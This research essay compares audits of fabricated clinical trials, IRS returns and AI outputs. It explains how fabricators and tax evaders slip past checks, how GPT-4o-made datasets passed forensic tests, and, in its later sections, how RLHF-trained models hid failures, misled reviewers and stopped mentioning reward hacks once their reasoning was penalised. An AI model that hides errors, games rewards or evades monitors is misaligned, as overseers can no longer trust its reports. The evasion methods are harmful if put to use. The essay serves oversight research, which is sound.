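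Researchers from six trials replied that they had found errors in their own papers, although nobody had pointed any out. Asking for data can therefore bring errors to light even if nobody reads the spreadsheet. Bramley did not check whether the data matched the reported results, so the 87% shows that authors will send something but doesn't establish that the data are real.

*Can I trust this paper?* describes an editor, T. Miyakawa, who requested the data behind 41 papers because their results looked too good. Authors withdrew 21 of them at once, and he rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or did not match the paper. Only one of the 41 remained, though some authors may have withdrawn for innocent reasons, such as lost files.

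A rejected trial can still be published elsewhere. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, 21 of them in other journals. Removing a published paper is slow. Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to journals about 891 papers they considered untrustworthy (*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, 2025). Journals had decided on only 30% of them by April 2024, and the estimated median wait was 38 months.

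### Groups that are too alike

Editors can also look for invented data in the report itself. Most reports include a *baseline table*, which compares the groups' average age, weight and so on before treatment. Because patients are assigned to groups at random, the groups should differ slightly, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

Suppose that each of two groups has 50 patients and that ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The standard error of the difference in average age, meaning its typical size under random allocation, is

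$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 2 \text{ years}$$

The averages will be less than one year apart, or half a standard error, in about 38% of honest trials. A report of average ages of 54.1 and 54.6 is therefore quite ordinary. But if the table lists ten unrelated characteristics and all of them are this close, the probability is

$$0.383^{10} \approx 0.00007$$

or about 1 in 15,000. Groups can also be too different, and the test looks for both.

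Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, describes fabricators who made the groups in their tables closely alike to get through peer review. This similarity alerted people who later examined the statistics. Madoff's returns were also suspiciously smooth.

The test works best on many trials by the same author, because small oddities add up. It helped expose the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, who had 183 retractions by 2017, according to Retraction Watch. It is much weaker on a single trial. In the study of 526 submissions, 16% of the trials with false data had a baseline p-value below 0.01, compared with about 3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of nearly six. But a journal that requested data only from trials below that threshold would have missed 84% of those with false data. The ratio is also probably too high, because low p-values had prompted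 many of the early requests for spreadsheets.

Honest trials also fail the test. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) applied it to 568 trials from many fields of medicine. By chance, 10% should have had results in the extreme ranges, but 26.2% did. Some trial authors had probably confused the standard deviation with the standard error, which could account for about a fifth of the extreme results. The usual calculation also treats a patient's characteristics as unrelated although, for example, heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure. When the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the characteristics, the share of trials with groups that were too alike fell from 7.9% to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance.

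Screening many trials will also turn up a few strange tables by chance. Barnett screened 2,245 trials and gives one example in which all twelve differences were within 0.7 standard errors of zero. If the characteristics are unrelated, that should happen in about one in 2,800 tables, so finding one is not surprising.

He also compared two versions of the test on simulated tables. The older version flagged 95% of tables in which he had copied half of one group's figures from the other, but it also flagged 19% of tables with the same mix of measurements and no copying. His own version flagged almost none of the tables without copying, but only 16% of the copied ones. False alarms are acceptable when an editor uses the test to decide whose data to request, but not when an editor uses it to accuse people of fraud.

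### Should editors publish their tests?

In 2017 Carlisle published an analysis of more than 5,000 trials from eight leading journals. The method was free for anyone to use. In an accompanying editorial, John Loadsman and Tim McCulloch warned that if all journals adopted it, dishonest authors could learn to produce data that would pass. They thought this would be "quite easy" but declined to explain how.

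Andrew Klein, the editor of Anaesthesia, replied to Retraction Watch that plagiarism software is also freely available, yet his journal still received plagiarised papers every week. He also said that it is extremely difficult to imitate nature and the random distribution of patients' characteristics. *Tools of the data detective* adds that people have less incentive to fabricate data if they know that others can detect it, and this deterrent works only if the test is public.

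The plagiarism comparison shows that many cheats are careless. But like a collection of recognised scams, it leaves out the cheats who succeeded, in this case by running the software first and rewriting whatever it found. Publishing a test may still be worthwhile if most fabricators are careless, and the copied rows in so many spreadsheets suggest that many were.

Klein's other argument works against people who make up numbers by hand, but not against anyone who can write a short program. The program can draw 100 imaginary patients from one population and divide them at random. Because the division really is random, the two groups will differ by about as much as they would in an honest trial. The baseline test therefore flags the fabricated trial as often as an honest one, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. The test also doesn't limit the size of the false treatment effect, which the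 fabricator can add afterwards without changing the baseline table.

Whole spreadsheets are harder to simulate, because age, blood pressure, visit dates and results must all relate to each other as they do in real patients. For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model far behind those of late 2026, invent 12 datasets for fictional trials of eye treatments. The datasets failed 103 of 304 forensic tests (33.9%). For example, some patients' names did not match their sex, some first visits fell on weekends, and some measurements that should have been related were barely correlated.

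The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these faults. Its 12 new datasets failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%). Four passed the examination as authentic, and the other eight still had suspicious features. Because the instructions drew on the results of the first examination, the experiment shows how well a model can evade checks it has been told about, which is what Loadsman and McCulloch feared. It is weaker evidence of how well a model can evade other checks. One of the researchers, Matthias Wjst, had earlier argued in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* that credible fake data were much harder to produce than news reports suggested, but a third of the improved datasets passed.

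A fabricator may not need to simulate natural variation, because data from real patients already contain it. Suppose a real trial has 50 patients in each group, and 20 in each suffer a complication. Changing "yes" to "no" for ten treated patients leaves 10 complications against 20, a statistically significant difference on a standard test (p = 0.03). In a typical spreadsheet of 4,500 cells, those changes affect one cell in 450. The baseline table is still genuine, no rows are copied, and nearly every relationship in the data is intact.

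Patient-level data take more work to fabricate than summary tables, but the authors still supply the data. Ioannidis notes that a shared dataset is a final version, which may have gone through dozens of rounds of cleaning and manipulation. To catch the ten changed outcomes, someone would have to compare the spreadsheet with hospital records that the authors could not alter.

Journals have little power to arrange this. They usually have to ask the authors' own institution to investigate, which has a reputation to protect. When Carlisle wrote his paper, the journal had been waiting more than a year for the institution to finish investigating the trial he had edited. He and his colleagues had also spent many hours trying and failing to contact ethics committees and regulators in other countries.

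## Tax returns: audits chosen by suspicion, at random, and by third-party reports

Unlike medical journals, tax authorities have outside records for much of the income they check. Employers and banks tell the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each person, so it can check those amounts without judging whether a return looks honest. For other income, the IRS must decide which returns to examine. It picks most of them because they look suspicious and a few at random.

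The figures below cover both wilful misreporting and mistakes made through confusion or carelessness. The IRS doesn't have the data to separate the two, according to its *National Research Program Overview* (2023), a section of its staff manual.

### Scoring returns for unusual entries

In 1960 IRS staff still chose returns by reading them, and different readers applied different standards. In 1971 the agency introduced a statistical score called the discriminant function, or DIF. In the 1980s Hiniker explained in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS* how he and his IRS colleagues built it.

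They started with a random sample of returns that auditors had examined in depth. One group consisted of returns on which the audit had raised the tax a lot, and the other of returns on which it had changed little or nothing. For each entry on the form, they worked out how common each range of amounts was in the two groups. Dividing one share by the other gives a likelihood ratio. Hiniker illustrates this with invented figures for a single entry, on which low amounts are suspicious. Some of the ranges were:

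| Amount reported | Returns that need an audit | Returns that don't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $201 to $225 | 20% | 8% | 2.5 |
| $226 to $250 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| $251 to $300 | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| $301 to $375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 |
| $451 or more | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

A computer multiplied each ratio by a weight that accounted for entries that tend to go together, then added up the results. Each class of taxpayer had its own formula, usually with 10 to 15 entries, and the IRS audited only the returns with the highest scores. In a trial on 13,000 returns, scoring identified large tax changes better than manual reading or the older lists of criteria.

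The score depends entirely on what the taxpayer wrote. Suppose the entry in the table is income. Someone who honestly reports earning $210 gets a ratio of 2.5, while someone who earned $5,000 and reported $260 gets 0.8. The second person has hidden nearly all of their income, and needed only a rough idea of what similar people report to get the lower ratio. If every entry on a return falls in a range common among honest returns, the total is low whether or not the entries are true.

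The cheat does have to be careful with every entry, because the formula adds the ratios themselves and not their logarithms. A ratio of 2.5 raises the total by 1.5 compared with a neutral entry, while a ratio of 0.4, which is equally strong evidence in the other direction, lowers it by only 0.6. With equal weights, one odd entry therefore outweighs two reassuring ones of the same strength.

The IRS and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees it, disagree about how well the DIF score works. TIGTA found in 2019 that in most classes of return, the highest scores did not lead to larger tax assessments than lower ones. The IRS replied that its random audits supported the models. Both could be right, because a score can separate the most suspicious returns from the rest without ranking those suspicious returns well. TIGTA reported in 2020 that audits of 1,142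 returns with combined losses of at least $100,000 raised an average of $53,183, a higher average than seven of the small-business division's ten field-audit strategies produced. The division still chose most returns by DIF score. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that unless the IRS knows how effective its selection models are, it may be burdening honest taxpayers and missing others.

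Income that someone leaves off a return is especially hard to score. The IRS built a second score to find it, using returns for 1974, and updated the formulas with returns for 1985. According to an IRS research paper, staff asked for another update in 1998. By then, the formulas could flag only the signs that had exposed people more than a decade earlier.

### Choosing returns by lottery

The National Research Program chooses returns for audit at random, so making entries look ordinary does not protect a return from selection. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme audited 105,167 taxpayers for tax years 2006 to 2013. It samples high earners more heavily, so someone who hides enough income might move into a group with a lower but nonzero chance of selection.

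The chance is small for everyone, though. The programme audited about 13,000 people a year in a country that files well over 100 million individual returns. Its main purpose is to measure how much people misreport and to supply data for the scoring formulas. Examiners must record every error, no matter how small it is or which side it favours. Returns without errors are equally important because the formulas need honest returns for comparison.

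Random selection determines only which returns an examiner looks at. An older programme checked every line, but the current one spares taxpayers some of that checking. Examiners first compare the return with information the IRS already has, then either accept it as filed or decide which questions to pursue. A plausible entry can't keep a return out of the random sample, but it may still lead the examiner not to look further.

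### Reports from employers and banks

Employers report each worker's wages to the IRS, and banks report the interest they pay. The IRS can compare these amounts with tax returns. If a worker leaves out $5,000 of wages, the amounts won't match, however ordinary the rest of the return looks. The IRS can check every return with such income this way, not only the suspicious ones.

People misreport far less of their income when a third party also reports it to the IRS. In the latest IRS projections, for tax year 2022, taxpayers reported wages with 99% accuracy but misreported about 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some rent and sole traders' earnings (Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). Earlier estimates, published in 2016, also cover the categories in between. People misreported 1% of wages, from which employers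 also withhold tax; 7% of income with substantial reporting, such as interest and dividends; 19% of income with some reporting, such as partnership income and capital gains; and 63% of income with little or no reporting.

The IRS says it based its 2022 projections largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, assuming that the behaviour found in those audits continued. An update due in fall 2025 is late.

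Outside reporting may not fully explain the pattern. Sole traders have to work out their own profits, so they make more honest mistakes than employees, who can copy a figure from a form. People who are willing to cheat may also choose work that pays in cash.

A Danish experiment gives better evidence. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately audited none of the others. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, but substantial evasion on income reported only by the taxpayer. Because third parties reported most income, evasion was modest overall.

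In the second year, audits and letters deterred some evasion. People who had been audited, or who received a letter, reported more of the income that only they could report. Neither had any effect on income reported by third parties, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it. The researchers randomised the audits and the letters but not the third-party reporting, so the experiment does not directly measure how much evasion a new reporting rule would prevent. Still, it is hard to argue that Danes were simply honest, since the same population evaded tax on income that nobody else reported.

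Matching fails when the taxpayer controls the third party. Guyton and colleagues discuss "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax. Their profits count as the owners' income, and each business sends the IRS a form showing each owner's share. In 2017, 66% of S corporations, a common type of pass-through, had a single shareholder. That owner can put a false figure on the business's form and copy it onto a personal return, so the two match. Madoff had a similar advantage as custodian of his clients' shares.

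### What the random audits missed

The random audits for 2006 to 2013 found that people in most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, compared with 0.6% for the top 0.01% of earners. If the audits caught all the unreported income, the richest Americans hid the smallest share of theirs.

Guyton and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested this with people whose evasion was discovered in another way. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign bank accounts. It took legal action against banks, which handed over customer records, and it let people avoid prosecution if they came forward and paid penalties. Many people then reported foreign accounts for the first time, and 187 of them had already been through a random audit. Auditors had flagged an unreported foreign account in fewer than five of those cases.

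Part of the explanation is that, before tax year 2009, the random audits did not specifically cover foreign account reports. Audits that did cover them included 41 people with US addresses who later disclosed accounts in tax havens. Most people who made such disclosures had probably been evading tax on the accounts, but auditors again flagged fewer than five of the 41. These samples are small. They also exclude anyone whose account an auditor had already found, because that person would have had nothing left to disclose, so auditors may have been somewhat better than the figures suggest. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% of earners appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits implied.

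Pass-through businesses were the other large gap. Auditors usually examined the owner's personal return but not the business's own return, and they found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of their partnership and S corporation income. In a separate programme for tax years 2003 and 2004, auditors examined 4,515 randomly chosen S corporation returns and found that the businesses had failed to report 19.5% of their true net income. Both programmes chose returns at random and used auditors from the same division, so much of the difference probably comes from which returns the auditors examined.

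Even the business audits may have missed the most elaborate schemes. They found under-reporting of only about 5% at large S corporations owned by the top 0.1% of earners. But such owners were especially likely to disclose later that they had used "micro-captive" insurance. In the abusive version, a business pays deductible premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner controls.

Among the top 0.01% of taxpayers, audits chosen on suspicion and done with the right tools can find more unpaid tax than random audits done without them. The IRS audited about 17% of this group on suspicion each year, some with the help of specialists in the affairs of the wealthy. These audits found an average of $967 million a year in extra tax, which means the group underpaid by at least 1.2% of what it owed, even if everyone the IRS did not audit was honest. The random audits put the group's unpaid tax below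 0.05%. That estimate is imprecise, but Guyton and colleagues calculate that it is still too low to be believable.

The IRS estimates how much its auditors miss by comparing them with each other. When some auditors find much more than others on similar returns, the difference suggests how much the others missed. For 2008 to 2013, this correction raised estimated under-reporting from 3.8% of true income to 10.7%, which implies that auditors found only a little over a third of the unreported income. The method assumes that the best auditors find everything, so it can't correct for what all of them miss, which included nearly all the offshore accounts.

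The size of that shared gap is uncertain. In the random audits alone, the top 1% of earners account for 11.4% of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues add offshore and pass-through evasion under three sets of assumptions, which raises the share to 20.7%, 33.0% or 44.2%.

The gap could also weaken the suspicion score. The IRS uses random audits to decide which returns belong in the group that doesn't need an audit. If the auditors miss a sophisticated evader, the evader's return goes into that group, and the new formula will give lower scores to returns like it. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

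Guyton and colleagues also offer a theory of why the rich hide income in ways that survive an audit. An offshore company costs roughly the same regardless of the owner's income, so the expense is trivial for someone with a very large income. Frequent audits make it more worthwhile, if the auditors can't see through the arrangement. On this theory, more random audits of the same kind would lead some evaders to hide their income better rather than report it.

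Information from the banks exposed the offshore accounts. Since 2014, foreign banks have had to report Americans' accounts routinely, which extends third-party reporting to much of this income. The rule does not apply to accounts that belong to financial institutions, so an evader may be able to avoid reporting by turning a shell company into a shell bank. It is unclear how often this happens.

### The chance of catching at least one

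The two ways a random audit can fail, by not choosing a false return or by not seeing that it is false, fit into one formula. Let f be the share of outputs that are deceptive and s the *sensitivity* of the examination, meaning the probability that it exposes a deceptive output once someone examines it. A randomly chosen output is deceptive and gets caught with probability fs, so it produces no catch with probability 1 − fs. If the examinations are independent, all n of them produce no catch with probability (1 − fs)ⁿ. Therefore

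$$P(\text{at least one catch}) = 1 - (1 - fs)^n$$

With deception in 1% of outputs, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Chance of a catch in 300 examinations | Examinations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.2 | 45% | about 1,500 |
| 0.02 | 6% | about 15,000 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The third row is close to the offshore result, since four cases out of 187 would be a sensitivity of 0.02 if all 187 people were hiding an account when they were audited. Reviewers can make up for weak examinations by doing more of them, but only if the examinations sometimes catch deception.

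The same arithmetic limits what reviewers can conclude from finding nothing. If 300 random examinations turn up no deception, and each examination would catch any deception present, reviewers can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of outputs are deceptive. At a sensitivity of 0.2 that limit rises to 5%, and at 0.02 to about 50%. Reviewers therefore need to know the sensitivity of their examinations. The IRS got a rare chance to estimate its own when people it had already audited came forward about their foreign accounts.

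### When one miss is enough

Reviewing a random sample can reveal that a model deceives while still missing most of its deceptions. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them deceptive, and reviewers examine 300 at random. Even if they recognize every deception they examine, they will catch only about three and let the other 97 through. But they have a 95% chance of catching at least one and so learning that the model deceives, which may be all they need if they can then withdraw it and undo the damage.

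A tax authority can collect unpaid tax years later, and in Denmark, letters threatening an audit led some people to report more income. Someone who cheats every year also risks a random audit each year. Similarly, if reviewers check a random 3% of outputs and detect every lie in them, a deceiver who lies 100 times has a 95% chance of being caught at least once. One who lies only once has a 3% chance, or 0.6% if reviewers detect only 20% of the lies they check.

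Random checks are therefore poor protection against a single act that does irreversible harm, such as hiding one flaw in the software that controls a power station. To stop such an act, reviewers have to examine every output that could do that kind of harm before anyone uses it. They should select these outputs by what each one can affect, not by how dangerous it looks, because a deceiver can avoid selection by making a harmful output look ordinary.

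Even when reviewers examine every act, they can miss deception. If their sensitivity, s, the chance that they catch a harmful act they examine, is 0.2, four out of five such acts still succeed. Repeated attempts make it easier for reviewers to discover that deception is happening, but harder to prevent all of it. If k harmful acts are attempted and the examinations are independent, the chance of stopping every one is $s^k$. With a sensitivity of 0.99 and 100 attempts, that is about 37%.

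## Training a model on human approval: does it learn to look right?

Tax evaders and people who fabricate clinical trials make their falsehoods look ordinary on purpose. Training could lead a language model to produce ordinary-looking falsehoods without any such intent. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common training method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. Because only the errors that raters notice lower the reward, training does nothing to remove the ones they miss.

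### How selection can hide errors

Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. In theory, the model that scores best under this arrangement produces each output $x$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If a correct answer and an unnoticed error earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

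Suppose that this factor is 20 times as large for answers that raters approve as for answers they reject. With invented starting figures, an easy and a hard question might turn out like this:

| | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 83.9% | 5% | 20.8% |
| Errors that raters notice | 30% | 2.1% | 80% | 16.7% |
| Errors that raters miss | 10% | 14.0% | 15% | 62.5% |

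Training makes the model more accurate on both questions, but its remaining errors are much harder to catch. On the easy question, raters notice 75% of the errors before training and 13% after. On the hard question, most answers after training are wrong but approved, because the model rarely found the right answer before training. The result is even worse if raters prefer some unnoticed errors to the truth, perhaps because the truth is surprising.

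Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases an agent's expected reward if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. For example, if a violation earns one extra point and loses ten when caught, breaking the rule is worthwhile whenever the monitor catches fewer than one in ten violations. Baum argues that more training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive. The argument is about which behaviour earns more reward, and whether training finds that behaviour depends on what the model tries during training.

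### Reviewers who see only part of the work

Raters can miss an error because nobody shows it to them. For example, a coding assistant may do much of its work in the background while the user reads a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does in such cases.

Call the real course of events $s$, its true value $G(s)$, and the part the reviewer sees $O(s)$. The reviewer has beliefs $B$ about which events could lie behind what they see, and judges the work by its expected value under those beliefs:

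$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

With enough feedback, standard RLHF favours the model with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which may not be the one with the highest average $G$.

In their main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure loses a further $r$ points, because the user would object to it. If the log shows only the drivers, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

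In the next table, $r$ is 1 and the CUDA installation has a 50% chance of succeeding. The last two columns show the average value as it appears to reviewers, depending on how suspicious they are of a log that doesn't mention CUDA.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average value | Reviewer 50% sure of a hidden failure | Reviewer 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
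| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

Hiding errors is worse than showing them, but the less suspicious reviewer rates it higher, so training selects it. An open failure is worth −4 in total, while a silent log looks worth $1 - p(5+r)$ to a reviewer who suspects a hidden failure with probability $p$. Hiding therefore wins whenever

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

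With $r = 1$, training favours openness only if the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If users don't mind the hiding itself ($r = 0$), training favours hiding whenever the reviewer has any doubt.

Making reviewers more suspicious can backfire. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But a reviewer who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will rate stopping below an open attempt that will probably fail, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call it *overjustification* when a model gives up real value to make its work look better.

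Trusting reviewers can also reward work that the assistant never did. In a second example, the log shows no message when an installation succeeds. A reviewer who assumes that a missing message means success will give full credit to an assistant that never tried to install anything.

The researchers prove that when the model that looks best to the reviewer is not the best one, the reviewer must overrate its work more than the best model's, underrate it less, or both. They call the first case *deceptive inflation*. The proof uses the gap between a model's apparent and true value, which equals the average amount by which the reviewer overrates its work minus the average amount by which they underrate it. The model that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best model, so its gap is larger. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer,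 and it does not show how large the effect will be in practice.

It also assumes that the reviewer doesn't know the model's habits. A reviewer who knew them exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge correctly on average. In the example, once the assistant always hides failures, a silent log after an attempt always means failure. A reviewer who knew this would become suspicious enough that hiding failures would no longer benefit the assistant. Reviewers would therefore have to keep updating their beliefs as training changes the model.

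Developers could instead correct the training for what reviewers can't see. In three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF led to poor behaviour, this correction led to the best behaviour. But it requires knowing what reviewers believe, and even then their feedback may not be enough to determine what they prefer. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings of those logs can show how much people mind the suppression.

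### A test with real reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. The study compared two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve assigned problems.

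The researchers recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

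The researchers trained the question-answering model through RLHF with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. A pilot study had found that reviewers wrote about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

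| | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the reviewers did worse than chance. The figures for accepted errors cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in accepted errors is not explained by the model getting different questions wrong.

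Carelessness doesn't explain why reviewers did worse after the model was trained either. They used the full three minutes on the answers both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers did worse after training, depending on the setting. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten reviewers (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each of the question-answering settings).

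Before training, the question-answering model often made its errors obvious, for example by starting to defend one answer and ending by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the argument hard to refute even for people who checked it against the text.

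Wrong programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer of the errors that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs from the trained model could pass. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. The reviewer's tests missed the errors because training had already selected programs that pass simple tests, even though running a program is normally a better check than reading it. The full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, still exposed the errors.

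As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

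### What the training had left out

While trying to build on this experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The passages were stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut each story off after a few hundred. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

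The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. The model making the argument usually couldn't know the answer either, so this training corresponds to the hard question in the earlier table of invented figures.

The models' answers show how little they relied on the stories. When the critics ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The original researchers' starting model, before RLHF, chose "B" for 88.5% of the questions, which the researchers had not known. Someone reading one answer with its argument could not notice this pattern, but anyone who counted the letters in a batch of answers would see it at once.

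The critics then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and made some smaller changes. Their instructions also describe a system that marks which quotations appear in the story, which would reduce the reward for inventing evidence. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

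This is strong evidence against one part of the original result, the finding that approval rose while accuracy stayed the same. Training on approval can make a model much more accurate when the model is able to find the right answer and the reward model can compare an argument with the text. We therefore can't treat the original finding as typical of RLHF.

It is less clear which repair mattered. In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and the other changes but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it does not by itself explain the original pattern, which the critics attribute "entirely" to the missing text in their summary.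 The older model, or the lack of reasoning before the answer, must also have contributed.

The critics measured reward and accuracy but did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show how convincing the wrong answers are. In the repaired run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those a person given three minutes would accept. As the invented figures show, a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch.

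The critics also did not rerun the other question-answering setting, whose reward model had the same blind spot, or the programming experiment, because each run took eight large processors about three days and they had a small academic budget. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics thought these faults might explain part of the programming result but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it. That result is now the best remaining evidence from the original study, though it is based on ten students.

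Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design. The researchers said that people who judge long documents can't check everything in the time they have, and that developers with little computing power often shorten texts. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other aids.

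The reply has some force, because a rater who never opens the source is in much the same position as that reward model, and raters who already trust AI advice may seldom open it. But Wen and colleagues had presented their result as a natural consequence of standard practice, and by their own defence it shows what can happen when judges can't check the answer and the model can't find it. Those conditions are close to the ones Lang and colleagues analysed. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

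### Penalising what a model admits

In October 2026 Google described an accident that tests the same mechanism with a different judge. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning, often with software, for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning.

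Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, the use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while features of the finished solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

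A monitor that relied on the model's admissions could therefore have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the suspicious features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones became only about 10% less common. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

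In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. This evidence comes from only one pair of small runs, though, and no human approved or rejected anything in them. The model may also have stopped using certain words without concealing anything in a stronger sense, but a reviewer who depends on those words would miss the shortcuts either way. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

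The same problem affects reports of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may well be true, but the result is more convincing if the testers examined the finished work than if they relied on the models' own accounts of it.

### Training for a stricter reviewer

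If raters have known weaknesses, developers could describe them to the model. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attached a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they gave the model a description of a stricter evaluator than any in the training examples, hoping it would behave to that standard.

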